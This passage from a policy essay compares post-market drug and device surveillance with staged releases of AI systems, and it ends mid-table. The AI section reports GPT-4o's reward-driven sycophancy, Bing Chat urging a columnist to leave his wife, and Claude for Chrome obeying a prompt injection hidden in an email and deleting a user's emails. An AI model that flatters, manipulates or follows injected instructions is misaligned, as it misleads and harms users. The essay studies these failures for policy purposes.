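The Pepaxto case suggests that the reforms have made contested withdrawals faster, but it is only one case. Zepzelca shows that the process can go smoothly when the company agrees, but the drug had already been on sale for that use for six years. In the trial, patients who took it alone lived a median of 8.7 months, compared with 10.7 months for those on older chemotherapy. Makena had likewise been on the market for about eight of its twelve years before the trial result arrived. Faster hearings would help, but getting the evidence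 sooner would save far more time.

Patients may also resist losing a product they already have. Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. After several patients died of liver failure, the FDA demanded a halt to shipments. Parents campaigned to restore access, and the agency relented for patients who could still walk. Their campaign was understandable, since the disease is fatal and has few treatments, and it shows why officials find it harder to withdraw a product than to refuse to approve it.

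This record gives the fourth premise limited support. Regulators act on bad findings after a product goes on sale, but slowly unless the harm is dramatic or the company cooperates. A deadline for the evidence would help only if missing it had consequences, such as approval expiring automatically. Under a five-year limit, Makena would have left the market in 2016 unless Covis's predecessors had completed the trial or won an extension.

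A rigid limit would also remove some good drugs. Among American cancer drug uses that eventually won full approval, a quarter took more than 4.8 years to get it. A legislature could allow extensions, but Europe's experience suggests that officials may then grant them routinely. Officials should at least be more cautious when evidence is late, because *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that the most beneficial drugs tended to finish their confirmatory trials soonest. Europe's expiry rule did have some effect on belantamab mafodotin, a blood cancer drug, which left the market 3.3 years after authorisation, following a recommendation not to renew it. The authorities did not have to wait for its final due date.

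Most of these conditions concern whether a drug works and don't limit how many patients can take it. *Addressing Efficacy Uncertainties in Expedited Programs for Gene Therapy Products* describes European obligations to finish studies, follow patients for longer and keep registries, none of which limits exposure. Required safety studies can also stall. About four years after the autoimmune drug Tavneos went on sale, its study had enrolled only 21 of a planned 300 patients, according to *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026).

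An AI law that allowed general release in exchange for later studies would have the same weakness, and a popular model could gain millions of users before the first results arrived. Capping the number of users until the developer delivers the evidence would limit the harm. It would also give the developer a commercial reason to finish the studies quickly, which a company that already sells to everyone lacks.

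## How often surveillance after approval catches harms

Doctors found the brain infections linked to natalizumab because they were still following the patients in its trials. Most people who take a new drug are not in a trial, so someone has to connect their illness with the drug and report it, or find the connection later in health records. Regulators have spotted some very rare injuries within weeks but missed a common one for years, so the third premise, that someone notices a failure and reports it, depends heavily on what the failure looks like.

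### Passive reports and health records

Passive surveillance relies on people to send in reports. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which began in 1964 after thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects, accepts reports from health workers, patients and companies. The United States collects reports about vaccines through the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The National Academies' *Data Monitoring and Evaluation* (2025), a review of the CDC's vaccine monitoring, explains that the law requires health workers and manufacturers to report certain events after vaccination, while patients may report voluntarily.

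A report shows only that an illness followed a vaccination, which may be a coincidence. One way to look for suspicious patterns is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = (share of the new vaccine's reports that mention an illness) ÷ (share of other vaccines' reports that mention it).

Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports about a new vaccine (2%) mention fainting, compared with 0.5% of reports about other vaccines. The ratio is 4. Analysts typically investigate a ratio of at least 2 if they have three or more reports of the event and a statistical test suggests that chance is unlikely to explain it.

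This method doesn't require knowing how many people were vaccinated, but it is easy to distort. If publicity brought in another 1,000 reports, all about sore arms, the fainting ratio would fall to 2 even though the vaccine had not changed. The CDC had a similar problem with COVID-19 vaccines, because people reported far more than usual. It instead relied mostly on reports per dose, which it could calculate because the government tracked every dose.

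Active surveillance searches records kept for other reasons. The Vaccine Safety Datalink covers more than 12 million people in large American healthcare organisations. According to CDC's *About the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD)*, researchers check every week whether particular illnesses are more common after a vaccine than in a comparison group. They often use the sequential tests described earlier. They can also read individual medical records to confirm a diagnosis (Wisconsin State Laboratory of Hygiene, 2026). The FDA's Sentinel system monitors drugs in a similar way, largely using insurance claims. A case counts even if nobody suspects the product, but the records miss any harm that never leads to a medical visit.

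A signal goes through several checks before it leads to a decision. Doctors first review the cases to see whether they form a plausible medical pattern. Researchers then estimate the extra risk by comparing vaccinated people with unvaccinated people, or with the same people at other times. An expert committee weighs that risk against the vaccine's benefits and advises the CDC on its recommendations. These steps take time, so officials sometimes have to act before the estimate is firm.

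### What counts of safety actions measure

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 71 of them (32%) had had at least one safety event, defined as a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the FDA's strongest kind) or a safety communication. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Drugs with accelerated approval had safety events at 2.2 times the rate of other drugs, after adjustment for other differences.

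Small, short trials help explain why so many risks emerged late. KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals* reports earlier work by the same group, which found that most of the main trials behind approvals had fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less. Such trials easily miss side effects that are rare or slow to appear.

The 32% is the share of drugs on which the FDA acted, not the share of harms that surveillance catches. Calculating the second figure would also require knowing how many harms the FDA never found. A low share of drugs with FDA action could mean that the drugs were safe or that nobody looked hard for harms.

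*Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* identified 53 new medicines that had prompted a warning or withdrawal in at least one of four countries. France's regulator issued warnings about 50 of them, and Spain's about only 21. Because the drugs were the same, most of the difference must come from what the regulators noticed or chose to announce.

The rate also depends on what researchers count. In *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, 69.2% of the rare-disease drugs studied had a later change to their safety label, but only 14.5% had a serious one. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) found later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs. Most of these actions added entries to the label's ordinary list of warnings, and only six drugs received a new boxed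 warning.

Mooghali and colleagues also found some evidence that closer study reveals more safety problems. When the FDA had asked for safety analyses as part of a confirmatory trial, 12 of 13 drugs later had a safety action, compared with 24 of 39 other drugs. But the sample is small, and the FDA may have asked for these analyses because it was already worried about those drugs.

In 2007, Congress gave the FDA more power over drugs already on sale, including the power to require safety studies and label changes. In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues examined 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019 to see whether this helped. The FDA took safety-related action on 130 of them (23.2%). Across all the drugs, the reform made no statistically significant difference to how soon the FDA first acted. But among drugs with an action in their first five years, the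 median time to the first one fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. The researchers, quoted in AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, suggested that the FDA's new power to impose label changes may explain this, though their study could not prove it.

Even 1.8 years is a long time for an AI model, which its developer may replace within months. Regulators may also issue a stronger warning years after the first. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* found that most new boxed warnings for this class of drugs came after an ordinary FDA warning, with a median gap of 3.6 years.

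### How many cases people report

Researchers can measure under-reporting by searching intensively for side effects in a hospital or medical practice, then checking how many had reached the reporting system. Hazell and Shakir combined 37 such studies from 12 countries in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006). In the median study, 94% of side effects had gone unreported. The median was 85% in studies that looked for a particular serious reaction to a particular drug.

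These estimates are old, and phone and internet systems have since made reporting easier. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) still treats under-reporting as a major limitation, but it examines the causes and does not give a new rate. Hazell and Shakir's figure therefore remains a reasonable starting point, and it is close to the 5% reporting rate assumed in the earlier calculations.

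Even if 94% of cases go unreported, surveillance may catch more than 6% of dangers, because a regulator needs only enough reports to recognise each one. Suppose a drug harms one patient in 10,000 and people report 6% of cases. Among a million patients there would be about 100 cases and six reports, which might be enough if the injury is unusual. A stage of 30,000 people, as in the earlier table, would probably produce no reports. Under-reporting therefore makes surveillance much less effective in a small first stage than after general release.

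Extra reports of harm help only if someone can check them. In October 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) announced changes to how it documents and investigates vaccine injuries. The changes include a proposal to pay doctors for reporting suspected cases, according to the physician Jake Scott in CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*. Scott welcomes easier forms but objects that payment would increase the number of recorded injuries whether or not real injuries rose. His objection is sound if officials treat the reports as findings, but more reports could still be useful as leads for studies with a comparison group.

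### RotaShield, the Johnson & Johnson vaccine and Vioxx

RotaShield was a vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea in infants. The Johnson & Johnson vaccine protected against COVID-19, and Vioxx was a painkiller for arthritis. All three turned out to cause serious harm, but the time it took to act on that harm varied widely.

| Product | Time in use before action | Exposure before action | Injury | Extra risk |
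|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine | 6½ weeks | Nearly 7 million doses | Clots in the brain's veins, with low platelets | About 1 per million doses, from the first reports |
| RotaShield | 10½ months | About 1.5 million doses | Bowel obstruction | 1–2 per 10,000 infants |
| Vioxx | 5 years and 4 months | About 20 million Americans | Heart attacks and strokes | About 7 per 1,000 patients per year |

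Vioxx caused the most common harm, which also took the longest to act on. Its extra risk was thousands of times higher than that of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, but its victims were hard to distinguish from other people with heart disease.

The FDA licensed RotaShield in August 1998. In earlier trials of this and similar vaccines, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another, compared with one of 4,633 infants given a placebo. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but the CDC's advisers asked for monitoring. By 7 July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception.

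Fifteen cases were not clearly more than chance would produce. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* gives a background rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infants per year, or about one per 100,000 per week. At that rate, 1.5 million doses would be followed by 14 to 16 cases within a week by chance alone. VAERS had 11 reports of cases within a week of a dose among infants vaccinated before June.

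Other details made the reports alarming. VAERS had received only four reports of intussusception after any other vaccine in the previous eight years. Most of the new cases followed the first dose, usually within a week. Officials also knew that many cases would have gone unreported. Early data from Minnesota and a Californian healthcare organisation also suggested an increased risk after vaccination, although the Californian study included only three vaccinated infants with the condition. It estimated that the risk was 5.7 times higher in the week after vaccination, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 50.

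On 16 July, the CDC recommended suspending the vaccine without waiting for proof. Pausing vaccination until better data came in carried little risk, because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country. Later studies found that vaccinated infants were 30 to 37 times as likely to develop intussusception three to seven days after the first dose. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* estimates that people reported about half the cases, a far higher share than in the typical study Hazell and Shakir reviewed. VAERS had 112 reports by the end of the year, most of which arrived after the July recommendation.

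The Johnson & Johnson vaccine caused a much rarer but even stranger injury. On 13 April 2021, the CDC and FDA recommended pausing the vaccine after six reports of clots in the veins that drain the brain, with low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. Doctors hardly ever saw this combination, since low platelets normally make clotting less likely. European regulators had just linked it to AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, which works in a similar way, so doctors knew to look for it. Six cases were enough to prompt the pause because almost none would have occurred by chance.

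Active surveillance alone would probably have missed this. The Datalink covers less than 4% of Americans, so its members would have received roughly 250,000 of the doses. At the rate seen in the first reports, there was about a 20% chance of at least one case among them. Even if people reported every case, a limited release would have needed about 3.4 million recipients for a 95% chance of seeing one.

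Vioxx had the opposite problem because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis. Few doctors had reason to blame a painkiller for any one heart attack, and individual cases could not reveal a doubling of the rate. In 2000 a large trial found several times as many heart attacks among patients on Vioxx as among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck, the manufacturer, argued that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not test this explanation.

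Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004 after a trial revealed a cardiovascular risk that passive reports from millions of patients had not. The trial compared Vioxx with a placebo in thousands of patients to test whether the drug prevented bowel polyps. Patients on Vioxx had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years, compared with 0.78 for those on the placebo. By the formula used earlier for comparing two rates, a trial would need about 3,400 patient-years in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and this trial had slightly fewer.

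An AI failure could resemble either the clots or the heart attacks. One report may be enough to reveal that a chatbot told a user to drink bleach. But individual reports will rarely reveal that a chatbot makes depressed users slightly more likely to harm themselves, because some depressed people harm themselves without using one. To detect that, the developer would have to compare similar people with and without access, and a staged release is a good opportunity to do so because some people are still waiting for access.

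### Hip implants and early measurements

Some harms are common but slow to appear. Manufacturers hoped that metal-on-metal hips, in which a metal ball moves in a metal socket, would outlast designs with plastic parts. In some patients, the implants shed metal particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, recalled its ASR hips in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of them. Data from the joint registry for England and Wales showed that 12–13% had needed replacement within five years.

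A stage does not need many patients to detect such a high failure rate. If 4% of ordinary hip implants need replacement within five years, about 160 patients in each group would give an 80% chance of confirming a rise to 12.5%. The difficulty is the five-year wait, which registries do not shorten, although they make the comparison easier by recording each operation and any later replacement.

Orthopaedic researchers can detect early signs that an implant may come loose. In radiostereometric analysis, a surgeon places tiny metal beads in the bone around the implant. Pairs of X-rays taken from different angles then show how far the implant has moved, to within a fraction of a millimetre. An implant that keeps moving during its first two years is more likely to come loose later. Researchers have proposed testing new implants this way in a few dozen patients, then in a larger study at several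 hospitals, before general use with registry monitoring.

A few dozen patients can suffice because each one supplies a measurement, whereas a count of failed hips learns little from those that have not failed yet. In an invented example, suppose movement varies between patients with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.4 mm. They need

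*n* = 2 × 7.85 × (0.5/0.4)² ≈ 25

patients in each group.

The measurement has to predict the harm that matters. Movement predicts loosening, but measuring it would not directly reveal metal particles, so the ASR might have passed unless researchers also measured metal in patients' blood. Accelerated drug approvals have the same weakness when tumours shrink but patients do not live longer. AI developers could also look for early measurements, such as how often a model encourages a user's delusion over a long conversation. But researchers would first have to show that the measurement predicts harm to users, as orthopaedic researchers did for movement by following patients for years.

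### Recalls of AI medical devices

The FDA clears most AI medical devices through a route called 510(k), which does not require companies to test them on new patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices, some repeatedly, making 182 recalls in total. Most of the recalls involved diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices.

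After adjusting for newer devices' shorter time on the market, the researchers estimated that 3.4% of devices had a first recall within one year and 8.2% within five. The first year therefore accounted for about 41% of the first recalls over five years, which suggests that a one-year stage would catch many faults but probably fewer than half. If the stage also capped the number of patients using each device, it would catch fewer faults at the same failure and reporting rates.

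Devices with no reported clinical testing had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too early. Another plausible explanation is that their devices are more widely used, so more people can discover a fault. The recall count leaves out software updates that fixed a fault without a formal recall. A department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

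*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) casts some doubt on the link between missing tests and recalls. It found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had an estimated 39% higher recall rate, but the uncertainty interval ran from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high. Devices flagged by a tool that monitors safety reports had an estimated fourfold higher rate, also with a very wide interval. This is modest evidence that safety reports can help identify devices that companies later recall.

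### What AI incident reporting has and lacks

For AI more generally, the closest thing to VAERS is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and failures. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) analysed 480 of its incidents from 2020 to 2026, excluding scams and other deliberate misuse. Organisations' own monitoring revealed only 24 (5%) of them. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts exposed the rest. In 57.5% of the incidents, someone recalled, suspended or removed the system, usually after outside pressure.

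The 5% figure may understate how often developers detect failures. If a company finds and fixes a problem quietly, it may never enter the database. The researchers also searched the reports for keywords, so they may have missed monitoring that journalists did not mention. Still, the finding shows that many failures became public before anyone knew whether the developer had noticed them. The database cannot provide failure rates because nobody outside the companies knows how much each system was used.

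Developers can have much better data than drug companies. A company that hosts a model can record which version answered, what the user asked and how many conversations took place. It can search all the conversations for a newly discovered fault without waiting for reports, as OpenAI did in its studies of past conversations. It can then rerun the same conversations to see whether a repair works, whereas a drug company cannot repeat a patient's illness with a different dose.

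Medicine is much better than the AI industry at finding out what happens to people after they use a product. A doctor may see the patient again, and the patient's health record may show a hospital visit that neither of them connected with the drug. A chat log usually ends before the user acts on the advice. Medicine also has standard names for injuries, background rates for many of them, and legal duties to report some of them to a regulator. Vaccine companies do not control the Vaccine Safety Datalink's records, whereas AI developers control their own logs, as Cruise did with the video of its crash.

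The Datalink offers a practical way to reduce that control without publishing private conversations. Outside researchers submit a study plan. If the Datalink's committee approves it, the analysis runs behind each organisation's firewall, where the health records stay, and only the combined results leave. A law on staged deployment could require developers to accept similar studies during each stage. The law could also fund follow-up interviews with a random sample of consenting users, including people who had not complained, to find harms missing from the logs.

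## What AI companies' own limited releases caught and missed

AI developers have staged some releases voluntarily, and these provide a small record of what staged release reveals. Because developers control their own logs, most of this record is what they chose to publish and what users or journalists found themselves.

Six releases between 2019 and 2026 are useful because public sources describe both how the developer limited the release and what happened afterwards. They are not a representative sample. The record probably omits many successes, because developers have little reason to announce faults they find and fix during a preview, and probably contains too many failures, because public embarrassments attract reporters. In all six cases, the developers chose the limits themselves. Releases in which a government intervened, such as Claude Fable 5's, raise separate questions.

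### GPT-2 and Bing Chat

OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes during 2019: 124 million parameters (the model's weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases gave the company time to study the risks as the models grew. Anyone could download each version, so the stages limited the model's capability but not its number of users, and OpenAI could not take a version back after releasing it.

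In August OpenAI said, as an informal check, that a partner's findings or malicious use of the third version of GPT-2 could change its plan to release the largest one. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but a Cornell survey found that people rated text from the largest version only slightly more credible than text from the next largest (6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72). OpenAI took this small increase as a reason to release the largest version, and it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

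The staged release of GPT-2 gave only weak evidence of safety, because people ran the model on their own computers, where OpenAI could not see what they did. Other groups had released larger models by the time OpenAI released the last version, so holding it back would have achieved little. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned whether all the fanfare was warranted. GPT-2 may have been too weak to cause much harm, in which case its release could not test whether staging works.

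In February 2023 Microsoft added Bing Chat, a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology, to its search engine and opened it to selected testers in more than 169 countries. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, reports that 71% of testers' ratings of its answers were positive. But in conversations of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or drift into a tone Microsoft had not intended. In the best-known case, it produced messages declaring its love for Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, and urging him to leave his wife.

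Within days, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges and each user to 50 exchanges a day. This contained the problem without closing the preview and inconvenienced few people, since most found their answer within five exchanges. Only about 1% of conversations had reached 50 messages. At that rate, a tester who held 100 typical conversations before launch would have had a 37% chance of never reaching that length, so a small internal test could easily have missed the fault. Microsoft (2023) called the preview critical to its ability to admit more users when it announced wider plans for Bing in May.

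Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab", but it had apparently already appeared in an earlier live test. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, describes a complaint that a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022. The user quoted insults from a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney, including the words in Mollman's title. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but they closely resembled what testers saw three months later. Microsoft confirmed that it had begun testing Sydney, a forerunner of Bing Chat based on earlier models, in India in late 2020.

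Microsoft may have acted on such complaints without solving the problem. A Bloomberg report in The Star (2023) says the company had spent months adjusting its models to fix aggressive replies. But Ben Schmidt, a data specialist who drew attention to the forum post, noted that the Microsoft representative who answered it seemed to have no idea what was going on. A complaint that gets no further than a customer-service forum does little to help the people deciding whether to launch. OpenAI, Microsoft's supplier, had also advised it not to rush the launch without training the model further, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*.

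### A year of volunteers for Google's AI Overviews

Google spent much longer on its first stage. In May 2023 it began showing AI-written answers above its search results to Americans who signed up for an experiment called Search Generative Experience. A year later it released the feature to everyone in the United States as AI Overviews.

Gizmodo's *‘Benefits of Slavery’* reported in August 2023 that Google's search experiment had listed advantages of slavery and given cooking instructions for *Amanita ocreata*, a deadly mushroom. The instructions said to use enough water to draw out the poison, which does not dissolve in water. Lily Ray, a search consultant, had found the problem by trying searches likely to cause trouble. Google changed some of the answers and stopped generating answers for some searches. The limited release had caught these serious errors early, although Ray thought Google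 should have done this work in private.

Lifeboat Foundation's *Google's AI Still Giving Idiotic Answers Nearly a Year After Launch* describes a Washington Post test of Google's AI search feature shortly before its general release. The feature no longer defended slavery, but it still invented details, including some about a San Francisco restaurant that did not exist. Google released it anyway because it considered the feature about as accurate as the short extracts it already showed above search results, and because a search company that waited for perfect answers would never release anything.

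Within two weeks of the general release, users were sharing answers that recommended eating rocks and using glue to keep cheese on pizza. Google's *AI Overviews* traces the advice about rocks to a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. The advice about glue came from a joke on a discussion forum. Google had tested the feature with deliberate attacks, samples of typical searches and a share of live traffic. But hardly anyone had ever asked how many rocks to eat, so these tests and a year of use by volunteers were unlikely to reveal the fault.

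Google then made more than a dozen changes, including limiting the use of satire and forum advice in AI Overviews. It reported that fewer than one in 7 million different searches with an AI Overview had produced an answer that broke its content policies. At a rate of one in 7 million, a tester would need about 21 million different searches for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer. Google's figure excludes answers that were false but didn't break the policies, so it doesn't show how common errors were.

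Outside estimates of how far Google cut back the feature are also hard to interpret. Fortune (2024) cited research by the marketing company BrightEdge, which found that the share of searches with an AI Overview had fallen from 84% to 15%. But BGR's *Google Search Now Shows Fewer AI Overviews, But The Problems Aren't Fixed* makes clear that the 84% came from the volunteer experiment, so some of the fall may reflect the move to a more cautious public version. Google disputed the figures because BrightEdge had looked at a narrow set of searches.

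### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users excessively and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI had first tried the update on a small share of users. This is the clearest example of a limited release that had plenty of users but still led to the wrong conclusion about the update.

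OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the fault arose. In the last part of training, OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals and adjusts the model to favor high-scoring replies. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. People sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI also changed how the model used more recent data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

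The update then went through several checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good, but no test measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests, mostly for direct harm by malicious users | No result that stopped the launch |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some thought the model felt slightly "off" |
| Trial on a small share of users | Users liked it |

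The trial was an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and the company compares them with users of the old one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, and report that the company compared several candidates this way. Users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, and set up an internal chat channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the team's concerns.

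A larger trial would have made this mistake more likely. The failure was common enough to find without more users, but OpenAI measured success by approval and return visits, which flattery tends to increase. More users would only have made OpenAI more confident that people liked HH. Microsoft's 71% approval rating for Bing likewise revealed little about what happened in long conversations.

OpenAI began the general rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. It monitored how people used the update for the next two days, while users complained loudly about the flattery. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

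OpenAI responded quickly, but everyone already had the update before the two days of monitoring began. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If OpenAI had paused the rollout at 1% for the same weekend, about five million of them would have had the new version, probably enough to produce the same complaints.

The rollback also restored a version with some of the same fault. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and one of those was the March version that the company had just restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Altman and other leaders had already received strange emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever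 had.

More serious possible harms emerged over the following months. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. As with Vioxx and heart attacks, only a comparison group could show how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

OpenAI had more than enough users for such a comparison. After it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. Confirming a doubling of that rate would take about 34,000 users in each group, and confirming a 10% increase would take about 2.4 million, according to the formula used earlier for comparing two rates. Even 2.4 million is less than 0.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time of the April update. But OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress,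 and a short trial could have missed harm that took weeks to develop.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and planning an extra stage for volunteers. It also promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and an A/B test looked good. This change is sensible, but the company will keep facing commercial pressure to launch anyway. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

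### The Claude for Chrome pilot

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was more cautious with Claude for Chrome, a riskier product that can read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms for a user. Its main danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the model follows them. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude read a request to delete messages in an email that appeared to come from an employer, and it deleted the user's emails without asking for confirmation.

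Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a pilot in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to its paid Max plan. Before the pilot, Anthropic tested Claude on 123 cases covering 29 kinds of attack. When Claude acted without asking the user's permission, 23.6% of attacks succeeded, and new defences reduced this to 11.2%. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, called the lower figure "still a catastrophic failure rate". The default settings were safer because Claude had to ask before taking risky actions, and Anthropic blocked financial sites.

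These percentages came from the company's own attacks, so the pilot didn't discover the danger. Anthropic wanted the pilot to show what its tests could not reproduce, such as how people really browse and what malicious content they meet. By November, Anthropic had opened the extension to all Max subscribers, after better defences cut the success rate of a different set of attacks from 10.8% to 1.9% for one model and from 7.6% to 1.4% for its new model, Opus 4.5. In 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced that every paid plan now included the extension. By then, the company had retired its original test because no attack in it still succeeded against its latest models.

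Neither announcement reports how many attacks pilot users encountered. The later one lists real-world monitoring, automated attackers and outside experts as sources of the attacks used to train Claude, so users may well have contributed. But the published evidence for widening access came almost entirely from internal tests. The release was still gated in a sense, because Anthropic expanded access only as those results improved.

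The results also depended heavily on the attackers' skill. In the earlier test, 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with the best defences available in November 2025, but 16.7% succeeded in a later test with stronger attacks from professionals. The pilot was poorly suited to checking which test was more realistic for real users. Even if none of its 1,000 users had suffered a successful attack, the risk could still have been as high as about 3 in 1,000 users over the pilot, by the rule of three. Criminals also have little reason to design attacks for a product with 1,000 users, and Anthropic advised those users to avoid sites with sensitive information. The risk could therefore rise after general release even if the product stayed the same.

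### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software, and the company wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. On 7 April 2026 it gave the model to a small group of organisations that maintain important software, through Project Glasswing. Willison (2026) supported the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

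Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a late-May update, reports that about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious weaknesses in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Claude model. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Experts checked 1,752 of the weaknesses the model had rated as serious and found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated.

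The weaknesses found through Glasswing were in other people's software, not in the model. They show how much damage someone could do by misusing the model, but they are little evidence of whether it misbehaves when used as intended. Glasswing's main benefit was therefore time for repairs, which were slow. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious weaknesses to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly.

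Glasswing also began more like tiered access than staged deployment. InfoQ (2026) reported in April that Anthropic would not release Mythos Preview to the public and would use the findings in later Claude models. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations once they met its security requirements, and said it wanted to offer similar abilities to everyone when it had strong enough safeguards against misuse (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Wider release therefore depends more on progress with safeguards than on what the partners experience. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, which limited how long its own restraint could delay access to such abilities.

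Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the restricted model on the day Anthropic announced it. They reportedly used it regularly afterwards, though not for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) adds that one of them worked for an outside contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. When a model is restricted because attackers could misuse it, the security of every partner and supplier matters as much as the number of partners.

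Anthropic chose its own partners and published the results itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), written when few such programmes existed, recommends that a neutral board choose who gets early access. Otherwise, testers might worry about losing access if they published unflattering results. A neutral board could also give access to kinds of users a developer would not think to invite.

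### Which failures the stages caught

The table sorts seven failures from these releases. A failure counts as acted on only if the developer's response kept it from reaching the next, larger group of users. The stages for GPT-4o include expert testing as well as the trial.

| Failure | Stage | Result | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat: strange replies in long conversations | Testers in over 169 countries, about three months | Caught in the stage | Limited conversations within days |
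| AI Overviews: answers defending slavery | US volunteers, one year | Caught in the stage | Changed or blocked answers |
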